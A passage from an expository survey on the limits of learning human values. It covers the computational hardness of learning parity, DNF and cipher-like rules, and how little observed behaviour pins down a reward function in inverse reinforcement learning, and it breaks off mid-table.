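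For parity rules, the averages give almost no information. Any two parity rules are uncorrelated, so a single query can be noticeably correlated with only a few of them. For all but at most 1/(4τ²) rules, the average you would expect if the judge tossed a coin is within τ of the true one, so it is a valid reply. Estimating an average to within τ = 0.01 takes about 10,000 judgements, and at that accuracy one query can rule out at most 2,500 candidates. With 2.6 × 10²³ candidates, a learner may need about 10²⁰ queries.

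Blum and colleagues quote a general version. If a class contains d nearly uncorrelated rules, a learner that does noticeably better than guessing must either make at least ½d^(1/3) queries or ask for a tolerance at least that fine. For all parity rules on 1,000 features, the bound is about 10¹⁰⁰. They also prove that a learner gains little from queries about small groups of judgements, such as how often two cases with an even number of shared features get the same verdict. If queries about groups of up to order log n judgements let a learner beat guessing on some class, queries about single judgements do too.

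This lower bound needs no unproved assumption, but it applies only to learners that work from averages. Gaussian elimination avoids it by combining individual judgements, provided they contain no errors.

The bound is relevant to neural networks because engineers train them by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numbers to reduce its average error on a batch of examples. These averages are much like statistical queries, although in theory a contrived network could escape the bound by using single examples at extreme precision. In 2022 Boaz Barak, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues trained several standard kinds of network on small parity problems. The networks learned them, but accuracy stayed at chance for a long time before jumping abruptly. The number of training steps before the jump grew roughly as n^O(k), close to the statistical-query limit. Their analysis showed that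 the networks had been making gradual progress before the jump, even though the error rate hadn't improved. Growth at that rate is manageable for three features out of 50 but prohibitive for ten out of 1,000.

### Adding as few judgements as possible

Each judgement added to a sum brings in more errors, so one way to limit the noise is to isolate a feature by adding only a few cases together. The algorithm of Blum and colleagues does this by choosing those few from a vast number of judgements.

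With 20 features, it could work like this:

1. Draw 2,048 judged cases and sort them into groups that agree exactly on features 11 to 20. There are at most 1,024 groups.
2. In each group, pick one case, add it to each of the others and discard it. Features 11 to 20 cancel out. At least 1,024 combined cases remain, and they involve only features 1 to 10.
3. Look for the combined case that has feature 1 and nothing else. It turns up about 63 percent of the time.
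4. Its verdict is the sum of only two verdicts, so it is right 82 percent of the time. Repeat with fresh judgements and take a majority vote on whether feature 1 matters.
5. Do the same for every other feature.

With more features, the algorithm splits them into more blocks and cancels one block per round. Each round doubles the number of verdicts in a sum, so using more blocks lets in more errors, but using fewer makes each block longer, which requires more judgements. Blum and colleagues balance the two by using about ½ log₂ n blocks, so the running time and the number of judgements are both 2^O(n/log n). For 1,000 features, this means five blocks of 200 and about 8 × 10⁶⁰ judgements, which no judge could supply. If the rule uses only ten of them, trying every candidate is far quicker. The method is only worth using when nearly any subset of the features might matter and there are 2^1,000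 candidates. Aggarwal and colleagues list a later variant that needs only slightly more than n judgements (n^(1+c) for a constant c above 0) but takes time 2^O(n/log log n).

The algorithm also showed that a problem can be hard for methods that rely on averages without being hard for every method. When only the first few features can matter (on the order of log n × log log n of them), it runs in polynomial time despite the errors, while no efficient statistical-query learner exists. For unrestricted parity rules, it is a conjecture that no polynomial-time method copes with errors. Cryptographers call this the hardness of *learning parity with noise*.

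If a judge's errors depend on the case instead of being random, the problem changes less than one might expect. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) explains that when cases come from fair coin tosses, known algorithms convert the problem with adversarial errors into the problem with random ones.

### A learner that would break a cipher

Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant found a different source of hard rules in public-key ciphers, in an argument that Servedio describes. Anyone can encrypt a message with such a cipher, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. An eavesdropper can therefore collect as many pairs of ciphertext and message as she likes by encrypting her own messages. Each pair is a labelled example of the decryption rule, with the ciphertext as the case and one binary digit of the message as the verdict. If she had a learner that generalised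 from these examples, she could read other people's messages. So if the cipher is secure, no efficient learner for its decryption rule exists.

A small example of the RSA cipher illustrates this. Alice picks the primes 5 and 11 and publishes their product, 55. To send her the number 7, Bob cubes it and sends the remainder after division by 55, which is 13. Alice uses the primes to work out the decryption exponent, 27, and recovers 7 as the remainder when 13²⁷ is divided by 55. An eavesdropper who knows only the product has no known efficient way to find the exponent without factoring the product. Factoring is easy for 55 but, as far as anyone has published, infeasible for the product of two 300-digit primes.

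Raising a number to a large power takes a complicated formula, so this argument alone covers only complicated rules. Kearns and Valiant shortened the rule by lengthening the description of each case. Instead of giving only 13, the description lists the remainders of 13, 13², 13⁴, 13⁸ and 13¹⁶. Because 27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1, decryption now only requires multiplying four of the five entries. The eavesdropper can compute the list herself, so the longer description doesn't help her.

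A formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can do this multiplication, and its length grows only polynomially with the number of digits. If taking cube roots in this arithmetic is hard, then no polynomial-time learner exists for formulas of polynomial length, whatever form its answer takes. The bound for finite classes shows that a polynomial number of examples would still contain enough information to learn the rule. These formulas are short compared with a list of all cases, but the decryption formula for a realistic key would be too long to state in one line.

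The argument doesn't depend on RSA. Valiant had already pointed out in 1984 that *pseudorandom functions* can't be learned efficiently. These functions are quick to compute, but no efficient test can tell them from random ones. They exist if any function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. They stay hard to learn even when the learner constructs its own cases and asks for the verdicts.

### Rules with a few grounds or a few features

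Legal and moral codes often look like a list of sufficient grounds. An act might be acceptable if the person consented and nobody else was harmed, or if it was an emergency and no milder act would have worked. Computer scientists call this form *DNF*, an "or" of several "and" clauses. According to Servedio, the fastest known algorithm for learning DNF rules of polynomial size over n features takes about 2^(n^(1/3)) time when the cases can follow any distribution. If each feature is instead set by a fair coin toss, the time falls to n^O(log(n/ε)) for an error of ε. This is because a clause that requires 20 particular features then applies to only about one case in a million, so the learner can ignore it.

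Even rules with very few clauses may be hard to learn in general. Daniely and Vardi proved, under an assumption related to the difficulty of certain random logic problems, that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn DNF rules whose number of clauses grows with n, however slowly.

The learner makes its task harder still if it insists on an answer in the same short form. Pitt and Valiant proved this for rules with three clauses, using the problem of colouring a network with three colours so that no two linked nodes match. They treat each node as a feature. For each node, they add an acceptable case that has every feature except that node's, and for each link, they add an unacceptable case that lacks only the features of the two linked nodes. A three-clause rule fits all these verdicts exactly when the colouring exists, because all the nodes whose acceptable cases satisfy the same clause can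 share a colour. A learner that could always find such a rule quickly could also solve the colouring problem quickly, and that problem is one of the hard problems known as NP-complete. Preferring the shortest rule that fits can therefore make the learner's computation harder.

The evidence is less settled for rules that depend on only a few features. Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson proposed ciphers whose decryption rules depend on only about log n of n features, or roughly 10 out of 1,000. If those ciphers are secure, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn such rules.

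### Which assumptions still stood in December 2026

All these results except the statistical-query bound are conditional. They have to be, because if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could find a fitting rule in any reasonable class.

| What is hard to learn | Assumption | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity rules, from averages alone | none | proved |
| Parity rules, with random errors | noisy parity has no polynomial-time algorithm | not refuted |
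| Formulas of polynomial length | cube roots modulo a product of two primes are hard | no published attack with ordinary computers |
| Rules that require passing many weighted-score tests at once | a problem about short vectors in general lattices is hard | not refuted |
| Three-clause rules, answered in the same form | NP-complete problems have no efficient randomised algorithm | open |
| Small decision trees, answered as DNF rules | the Exponential Time Hypothesis | refuted in October 2026 |

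The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* held that it takes exponential time to decide whether a formula made of clauses with at most three variables each can be made true. Cook (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* that Anthropic and OpenAI both published disproofs. A simplified version by Shiva Kintali gives, for every ε > 0, an algorithm that runs in at most 2^(εn) time, up to polynomial factors. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page elementary proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. These algorithms are still slower than polynomial, so whether P equals NP remains open.

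The refutation removes the support for one result in Servedio's survey, a lower bound on the time needed to learn small decision trees or DNF rules when the answer must be a DNF rule. The lower bound may still be true, but its proof relied on a false assumption. The refutation has less effect on noisy parity, since nobody had assumed that noisy parity takes fully exponential time. The algorithm of Blum and colleagues was already known to be faster than that.

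Late in the year, researchers were still assuming that noisy parity itself is hard. In June Aggarwal and colleagues called its hardness a foundational assumption in cryptography. In August a theorem in *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) assumed that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it at a constant error rate. In October Bangachev (2026), in *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem*, surveyed a variant in which each case has only k features and found large regions where no efficient method is known. Bangachev also mentions a recent algorithm that extends the work of Blum and colleagues and gets past known limits on a broad family of optimisation methods. The evidence for hardness is thus mainly that many people have failed to find a fast method. That evidence is weaker than it used to be, now that AI systems settle old problems in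 months.

A second set of assumptions involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding short vectors in a lattice seems to be hard. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic released four papers on lattices, one of which gives a quantum algorithm for the structured lattices behind two new encryption standards. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Now It Can Be Told* that problems on these structured lattices no longer count as hard for quantum computers, while problems on unstructured lattices apparently still do. A panel of cryptographers quoted by Martin (2026) in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* found no new attack by ordinary computers and estimated that the quantum attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations.

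The learning result in the table, by Klivans and Sherstov, relies on Regev's ciphers, which use general lattices, so the new algorithm doesn't affect it. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Han, Gao and Hu, September 2026) gives an algorithm for the unstructured problem, under certain conditions on the size of the errors, but its running time of about 2^(n/log log n) is still far from polynomial.

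The security of RSA is harder to judge. A large quantum computer could break it by factoring the product, so the assumption that RSA is secure applies only to ordinary computers. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses in other cryptography, but they have not named the algorithms, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). If RSA is among them, the cube-root row would lose its support, but Kearns and Valiant's argument would still work with any secure public-key cipher whose decryption rule is simple enough.

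In 2014 Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz derived several hardness results from a bold new assumption about random logic problems. Others soon refuted the assumption, but researchers then recovered many of the results from safer ones.

### Are human values built like ciphers?

Unlike ciphers, human values weren't designed to be hard to learn. Children also pick up much of their morality from the people around them within a few years, using the computing power of one brain, so that part must be learnable in feasible time from the evidence they get. The hardness theorems don't contradict this, because they only show that no efficient learner succeeds on every rule in a class, and a particular rule may still be easy to learn.

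Many moral considerations also lack the property that makes parity hard. Harm, for example, usually counts against an act whatever else is true of it. Servedio notes that if each relevant feature can only push the verdict one way, a learner can find these features by checking which ones correlate with the verdict. Suppose that 11 of 1,000 features matter and the judge accepts a case if it has at least six of them. If the judge errs 10 percent of the time, the judge accepts about 60 percent of the cases that have a given relevant feature and 40 percent of those that don't. With 2,000 judgements of random cases, counting will pick out all 11 features with more than 99 percent confidence, in about two million steps.

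Parity rules are easier to find when features are rare, as most are in life. Suppose each of the 1,000 features occurs in only 10 percent of cases, and the judge uses a parity rule on ten of them, again with 10 percent errors. Most cases have at most one relevant feature, so adding one more tends to turn a rejection into an acceptance. The judge accepts about 55 percent of the cases with a given relevant feature, compared with 46 percent of cases overall, so counting acceptances for each feature over about 20,000 judgements will reveal all ten. This method avoids the 8-million-year search but needs about 100 times as many judgements as the 200 that would otherwise be enough. At one judgement a minute, eight hours a day, the judge would need about 42 days to make them.

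Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins tested six groupings in 1961. People found the one that depends on a single feature easiest to learn and the three-feature parity hardest. If people pass on what they find easy to learn, rules like parity should be rare in a shared morality.

However, correlation between single features and the correct group doesn't fully explain the results. The second-easiest grouping was a parity rule on two features, such as "small and black, or large and white", where neither feature alone helps predict the group. Participants learned it faster than three groupings in which a single feature gave the right group for six of the eight objects, though later replications have not always found this advantage. The task was also very different from a search through 1,000 features, because participants saw only eight objects, repeatedly and with corrections.

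Children's ability to learn values from others is weaker evidence about what a machine can learn from isolated judgements. Children hear reasons and stories, and they can ask about cases they choose. Choosing the questions is enough by itself to make an unknown parity rule easy to find. Children may also start with a vocabulary that makes the rules short, as the feature Q turned the judge's three-feature parity into a single feature. An efficient procedure for learning human morality could exist but depend on starting points that evolution supplied and nobody has written down.

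People also don't have to learn all of their values from others. Children dislike pain and enjoy sweet food without being taught, so those values don't have to be simple enough to learn. A person can get on well in a community while agreeing with its members only about common situations, so even successful moral teaching doesn't show that anyone has inferred someone else's whole value function.

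## What observed behaviour leaves undetermined

An observer can learn more from watching someone act than from a list of their verdicts, because every step is a choice among several actions. But the observer usually still can't tell which reward function the person has, even with unlimited data and computing time, and even if it knows where every action leads and how the person's rewards produce their behaviour.

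Any behaviour is consistent with a person who doesn't care what happens. If every step earns the same reward, all policies are equally good, so whatever the person does is optimal. This is the extreme case of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell call *degeneracy* in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They suggest picking a reward function that separates the observed policy as far as possible from worse ones, which linear programming can do efficiently. This avoids the constant reward, but it only breaks ties and adds no evidence about the person.

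The set of compatible rewards has a simple shape. A policy is optimal if the person can never gain by taking some other action once and then returning to the policy. Under a fixed policy, the value of the future is a weighted sum of rewards, so each of these conditions is a linear inequality. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's theorem as follows. The policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

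(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

holds in every state. R lists the reward for arriving in each state, γ is the discount rate, I is the identity matrix, and P_a and P_π contain the probabilities of moving between states under action a and under the policy.

Take a corridor of three squares with a coffee machine on square 3. The person can step left or right forever, and a step into an end wall leaves them where they are. The observer sees that they always step right. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for arriving on the three squares and γ = 0.9, the inequalities reduce to two:

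r₂ ≤ r₃ and r₁ ≤ 0.1r₂ + 0.9r₃.

The first condition keeps the person at the machine once they are there, and the second keeps them from lingering on square 1. The rewards (0, 0, 0) satisfy both conditions. So do (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1), but these rank squares 1 and 2 in opposite orders. If a wall separated squares 2 and 3, a person on square 2 with rewards (0, 0.5, 1) would stay there, while a person with rewards (0.5, 0, 1) would move to square 1 and stay there.

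Amin and Singh distinguish this ambiguity from a harmless one. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes no choice in any environment. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1) express the same preferences in different units. They call this *representational* unidentifiability and remove it by rescaling every reward function to have a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. Rescaling does not resolve the disagreement about squares 1 and 2. They call that *experimental* unidentifiability because it comes from watching the person in too few environments, and they prove that watching the person in suitable further environments can remove it.

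Amin and Singh also class the constant reward, which describes a person indifferent to every outcome, as a case of representational unidentifiability, since no number of environments can rule it out. An indifferent person may happen to behave exactly like someone who loves coffee, so a learner that always recognised indifference would have to misjudge some coffee lovers. They therefore require a learner to succeed only with people who care about something.

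Adding a constant to the reward leaves the best policy unchanged only because the process in their model never ends. In the five-square corridor, reaching the coffee ends the walk, so an extra reward of 1 for every step would change the best policy. From square 4, stepping to the coffee would earn 2 and end the rewards, while pacing back and forth forever would earn a discounted total of 10.

### Which ambiguities matter

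Whether an ambiguity matters depends on what the observer wants to do with the reward function. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues make this precise in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). They treat a source of data as a function f that maps a reward function to the data that unlimited observation would produce. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), the reward functions R₁ and R₂ belong to the same group, and no amount of such data can tell them apart.

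A use of the learned reward is also a function, g, such as one that returns the best policy in some environment. The ambiguity is harmless for that use if every reward function in a group gives the same result, so that f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). In the three-square corridor, (0, 0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0, 1) are in the same group. This ambiguity is harmless when the observer wants the best policy for that corridor, but not for the corridor with the wall.

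If two reward functions lead to the same intermediate result, such as the same expected return for every action, then nothing the observer computes from that result can distinguish them. Skalse and colleagues can therefore prove a limit on identifiability for one such result and extend it to many kinds of data derived from it, including comparisons between courses of action.

They describe most groups by two changes to the rewards that leave behaviour as it was.

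### Moving reward along a path

In the five-square corridor, the walk from square 3 to the coffee earned 0 and then 1, for a discounted total of 0.9. Rewards of 4.5 and then −4 give the same total, because 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = 0.9. Both sets of rewards lead a person to walk to square 5, but a person with the first set wants coffee, while a person with the second loves arriving next to the machine and finds the last step unpleasant.

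The second set of rewards comes from the first by *potential shaping*. Choose a number Φ(s), called a potential, for every state s, with 0 for states where the process ends. Then change the reward for going from s to s′ by action a to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here square 4 has a potential of 5 and every other square has 0. The step onto square 4 gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and any step off it loses 5.

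Over several steps, almost all of these changes cancel. On a path from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the total discounted change is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀), so the potential of the middle state drops out. If the path never ends, the discounted potential of the latest state shrinks to zero, leaving only −Φ(s₀). Every course of action from the same starting state therefore changes in value by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. The person gains nothing by stepping on and off square 4, because the changes for the round trip add up to 4.5 + 0.9 × (−5) = 0.

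Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment, as long as the discount rate stays the same. With a discount rate of 0.5, a round trip between squares 3 and 4 earns 4.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2 under the shaped rewards. Going back and forth forever is worth about 2.67, while fetching the coffee is worth only 2.5, so a machine planning with these rewards would never reach the coffee. Under the original rewards, it would still walk straight there.

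### Moving reward between outcomes

Suppose an action leads to outcome x or outcome y with equal chance. The action earns 1 on average if both outcomes earn 1, and also if x earns 11 and y earns −9. Someone who maximises expected reward treats the two cases alike, so their choices can't show which one is true.

Skalse and colleagues call any change that preserves the expected reward of every action in every state *S′-redistribution*, because it shifts reward among the possible next states. Such a change can also assign any reward to an impossible transition, such as walking through a wall, so the observer learns nothing about how a person would feel about it.

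### Optimal and noisy demonstrators

How much else remains open depends on how the person plans. Skalse and colleagues work out the exact groups for three standard assumptions.

If the person behaves optimally, their policy determines the reward function up to any change that keeps the same best actions in every state. This allows a lot. An observer can give each state s any value Ψ(s) it likes and then find rewards R′ to match, as long as

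E[R′(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality for the best actions and strict inequality for all others. The average E is over the possible next states s′. Nothing in the behaviour fixes how far the other actions fall short.

The theorem assumes that the person sometimes takes each of the best actions when several are tied. A constant reward then no longer fits every pattern of behaviour, because an indifferent person would sometimes step left. If the person always chooses the same one of two equally good actions, the observer will wrongly conclude that the other is worse. Skalse and colleagues regard this mistake as mild because it never makes a bad action look optimal.

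A *Boltzmann-rational* person makes mistakes, but the worse a mistake is, the less often they make it. They choose action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where A(s, a) is the action's value minus that of the best action, and β measures how reliably they choose well. A *maximum-causal-entropy* person instead maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictable behaviour. They take their own later randomness into account when valuing an action, whereas the Boltzmann-rational person values each action as if they would act perfectly from the next step on.

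Both of these policies determine the reward function up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution, but no further. They are therefore strictly more informative than an optimal policy. Mistakes help because their frequency depends on how much value they lose. If a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 chooses one of two actions 90 percent of the time, that action's value must be ln 9, about 2.2, higher than the other's. An optimal person would choose it every time, whether the difference was 2.2 or 0.01.

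In the three-square corridor, a Boltzmann-rational person on square 1 with β = 1 steps left about 28 percent of the time if their rewards are (0, 0.5, 1), and about 40 percent of the time if they are (0.5, 0, 1). With enough observations, the two sets of rewards are easy to distinguish, although an optimal person would behave the same way under both.

The observer gets this extra information only because it knows the exact form of the mistakes. It must also know β, since doubling β and halving every reward gives the same behaviour. Inferring rewards without knowing how the person errs is a separate and harder problem.

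Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write out all the rewards that fit a maximum-causal-entropy person, for reward functions that depend only on the state and the action. They are

R(s, a) = f(s) + λ ln π(a|s) − γE[f(s′)],

where π(a|s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, λ = 1/β is the weight of the bonus for unpredictability, and f can be any function of the state. With 1,000 states and five actions, there are 5,000 unknown rewards. The observed frequencies supply 4,000 independent numbers, four for each state, and f leaves 1,000 free.

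The function f is the value of being in each state, including the bonus. Behaviour therefore shows how the actions in a state compare, but not how good it is to be in that state. For example, someone who dislikes a situation but makes the best of it can behave the same way as someone who enjoys it.

The simplest choice is f = 0, which makes the reward for an action λ times the logarithm of how often the person takes it. Although this reward contains no goals, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that it gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the same environment. The frequencies already reflect everything the person expects to follow from an action, which is why a step right on square 1 gets a high reward even though the coffee is several steps away.

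All this assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every state, but recordings show only the states the person visits. A Boltzmann-rational person tries every action now and then, so they eventually visit every state they can reach. An optimal person who starts next to the coffee machine and stays there never shows what they would do on square 1. According to Skalse and colleagues, the rewards in such unvisited states can be almost anything, as long as they don't make it attractive to go there.

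### When actions have new consequences

The action that led to x or y with equal chance now always leads to y. If both outcomes earn 1, the action is still worth 1, but if x earns 11 and y earns −9, it is now worth −9. The two reward functions gave the action the same value in the old environment, but the values differ by 10 in the new one. If doing nothing is also possible and earns 0, a machine that has learned (1, 1) when the true rewards are (11, −9) will take the action and lose 9 compared with doing nothing.

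Skalse and colleagues prove a theorem that holds for any true reward function and any pair of old and new environments. If each state-action pair whose consequences differ between the two environments is assigned an arbitrary number, some reward function gives exactly those numbers as the expected rewards in the new environment, yet differs from the true one only by S′-redistribution in the old environment. So if the consequences of enough actions change, the old data place essentially no limits on which actions are best under the learned reward.

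The proof needs only two equations for each such action. If someone wants the action to be worth L in the new environment, the rewards for x and y must satisfy

½r_x + ½r_y = 1 and r_y = L.

The solution is r_y = L and r_x = 2 − L, so L = −9 gives the rewards 11 and −9. With other probabilities or more possible outcomes, the first equation still fixes the average reward under the old probabilities, and the second fixes it under the new ones. Two different sets of probabilities are never multiples of each other, so some set of rewards always satisfies both equations.

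The theorem needs only a tiny change in the environment, but the rewards required can be extreme. If the chance of y rises from 50 to 51 percent, making the action worth −9 requires rewards of 501 for x and −499 for y. A learner that prefers moderate rewards would never choose these.

The theorem also depends on letting rewards vary with the next state. Many researchers let the reward depend only on the current state and action. An action then has the same reward whatever follows it, so S′-redistribution disappears and the theorem no longer applies. Skalse and colleagues point out that this restriction makes an assumption about the person that may be false. In the five-square corridor, it would attach the reward of 1 to stepping right on square 4 instead of to reaching the coffee. When builders put a wall in front of the machine, a system with that reward would keep walking into the wall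 and collecting 1 each time.

Even where the restriction is appropriate, it doesn't make transfer safe. Suppose x and y are rooms where the person can only leave, and they receive the reward on leaving. Whether the rewards are 1 and 1 or 11 and −9, they now depend only on the state and the action. The decision to enter still depends only on their average, which is 1 in both cases, so the observer still can't tell which pair is right.

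This second version applies potential shaping with potentials of −10 for x and 10 for y. If rewards could depend on the next state, shaping would also add 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for entering y, which would exactly offset the later loss. A reward that depends only on the state and action can include only the average adjustment for entering the next state, which was zero in the old environment. That adjustment is wrong once the action always leads to y. This is why *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* lists new dynamics and new discount rates among the cases where a learner needs the exact reward.

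The next table shows which uses are safe if the observer knows the policy in every state and the assumption about the person's planning is correct.

| Intended use | Optimal person | Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy person |
|---|---|---|
| Find a best policy in the same environment | safe | safe |
| Rank all policies in the same environment | not safe | safe |
| Plan where actions have new consequences | not safe | not safe |
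| Plan with a different discount rate | not safe | not safe |

### Acting on a set of rewards

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that the framework of Skalse and colleagues gives only a verdict of "safe" or "not safe". A single compatible reward function that leads to a different result is enough for "not safe", whether the loss from using it would be disastrous or trivial. They propose measuring the loss instead. For each policy, they find the compatible reward function under which it does worst compared with the best possible policy, and then they choose the policy whose worst case is least bad.

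Suppose the observer knows all rewards lie between −10 and 10. Since the rewards for x and y must average 1, the reward for y is between −8 and 10. When the action always leads to y, taking it could lose up to 8 compared with doing nothing, and doing nothing could forgo up to 10. The policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss takes the action with probability 5/9, which limits that loss to about 4.4. If the chance of y only rises to 51 percent, the action is worth between 0.82 and 1.18 under every compatible reward function, so taking it is right whichever of them is true.

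Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, note that planning for the worst case can be too cautious and is generally hard to compute. Many existing methods instead select any compatible reward function and treat it as the true one, which works if that function happens to be correct.

As a compromise, Lazzati and Metelli prefer to minimise the average loss over the compatible reward functions. Because a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, this amounts to planning with the average compatible reward. If all the possibilities between (10, −8) and (−8, 10) count equally, the average for the two outcomes is (1, 1), so the machine would take the action.

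But the average depends on the weight given to each reward function, and observed behaviour can't determine those weights. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving equal weight to all reward functions with values between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before the observer has seen any behaviour. They construct weights without this bias and derive a formula for the resulting average. Their method treats all behaviour as equally likely in advance, which is a reasonable default for a learner that knows nothing about people, but a learner should use any such knowledge it has.

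### How much data the estimates need

So far the observer has known the person's policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, it can only estimate the policy, and it may have to learn how the environment works at the same time.

One goal is to estimate the whole set of rewards compatible with the observed behaviour. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025) report in *Reward Compatibility* that known algorithms can do this with a number of samples that grows at most with the square of the number of states. These algorithms assume a small, finite environment and a simulator that can be queried in any state for the person's action or the result of any action. *Reward Compatibility* also proves that no algorithm can be this efficient when there are very many states, as in driving or flying a helicopter, even if the rewards and transition probabilities are linear combinations of known features.

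They avoid this obstacle by grading reward functions instead of sorting them into compatible and incompatible. The grade is the best possible return under a candidate reward function minus the return that the person's policy achieves under it. If the best policy would earn 0.92 and the person's earns 0.90, the grade is 0.02, and a small error in the estimates changes it only a little.

In an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, their algorithm estimates these gaps to within ε, with a probability of failure of at most δ, from about

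H³SA(S + ln(1/δ))/ε²

samples, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. With d known features, the number is about H⁵d(d + ln(1/δ))/ε², which doesn't depend on the number of states at all. Both formulas count what the algorithm needs to learn how the environment works by exploring it. They don't count demonstrations by the person, which are usually the scarcer resource.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how error falls with the number of demonstrated episodes, n. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features and fit the weights as if the person followed the maximum-causal-entropy model. The squared error in the weights then falls in proportion to 1/n. So does the excess mismatch between the person's behaviour and the behaviour that the learned reward predicts, measured against the best that the chosen features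 allow. Earlier guarantees for a closely related measure fell only as 1/√n. Halving the excess mismatch therefore takes about twice as many demonstrations under the new result and four times as many under the older ones.

With ten features, no chance events in the environment, and a bonus for unpredictability with weight 1, the expected squared error after n demonstrations is about 10/n, if the model is correct and n is large. After 1,000 demonstrations it is about 0.01. This measure gives more weight to errors in directions that strongly affect behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no method can do better in this setting, except by logarithmic factors. They leave open whether, in environments with chance events, any method can both use as few demonstrations as possible and be fast to compute.

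The result assumes that no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour, which a good choice of features can ensure, so it is consistent with the ambiguity that Skalse and colleagues found. If one feature were the adjustment that potential shaping makes for square 4, its weight would have no effect on behaviour and no number of demonstrations could determine it. The guarantee would then cover only the other weights. If the person doesn't plan in the assumed way, the estimate still converges at the same rate, but to the best-fitting weights, which may not reflect anything the person cares about.

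Other methods allow more flexible rewards and choose one representative from each group. Belomestny and colleagues first estimate how often the person takes each action, then use least squares to select one reward function from those that fit. Their guarantees hold for a single long recording whose successive observations depend on each other, and the error bound grows as the learner considers a richer class of policies. They state that the least-squares choice is a convention and that the ambiguity remains.

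Economists often make the stronger assumption that the reward for one action is known in every state, for example that doing nothing always earns 0. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* extends this to any known weighted average of the rewards in each state, and proves that such an assumption singles out one reward function. The remaining error comes from estimating the person's policy and the long-run value of actions, and both parts can shrink as data accumulate. But if the assumption is false, for example because doing nothing is painful in some states and pleasant in others, the estimate will settle on the wrong reward function however many demonstrations the person gives.

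## When the errors of the person observed are unknown

The ambiguities in the last section remain even when the observer knows how the person plans. Usually the observer doesn't know that either.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the result of two unknowns: a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner covers everything between what a person wants and what they do, including false beliefs, haste and temptation. They assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's policy π completely, and so can already predict every action. The remaining task is to split π into a planner and a reward function such that p(R) = π.

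### Any reward fits any behaviour

Without assumptions about the planner, a person's policy doesn't rule out any reward function. For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π, since a planner can return π whatever reward function it receives. For example, a person who always walks to the coffee machine may love coffee, hate it or be indifferent to it, if their preferences don't affect their actions.

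Watching the person in more environments, as Amin and Singh propose, doesn't help, because a planner can ignore the reward function in every environment. Probability theory doesn't help by itself either. The probability of the behaviour given a reward function is an average over planners,

P(π|R) = Σₚ P(π|R, p)P(p),

so the observer can't calculate it without first deciding how likely each planner is.

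A machine that has to act on the person's behalf could try to limit its worst-case regret, but no policy can guarantee less than half the maximum regret. For any reward function R, the opposite function −R fits the behaviour too. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regrets under R and −R add up to the gap between the best and worst results possible under R, so at least one of them is half the gap or more. Applying this to the reward function with the largest gap gives the bound, which Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. Suppose the machine must choose between two rooms, one worth 1 and the other −1. The maximum regret is 2. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever room is the good one, and no other way of choosing has a lower worst-case expected regret.

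### Explanations without goals

The theorem matters because some of the absurd explanations are very short. A learner choosing rules for labelled cases can prefer short ones, but that preference would not exclude these explanations. Suppose a person at a fork wants coffee and goes left, although the coffee machine is on the right, because they have mixed up the two sides. The table gives this explanation and three *degenerate* ones.

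| Planner | Reward for left | Reward for right | Why it returns "left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-up: swaps the sides, then picks the better one | 0 | 1 | the 1 seems to be on the left |
| Indifferent: goes left whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | it always does |
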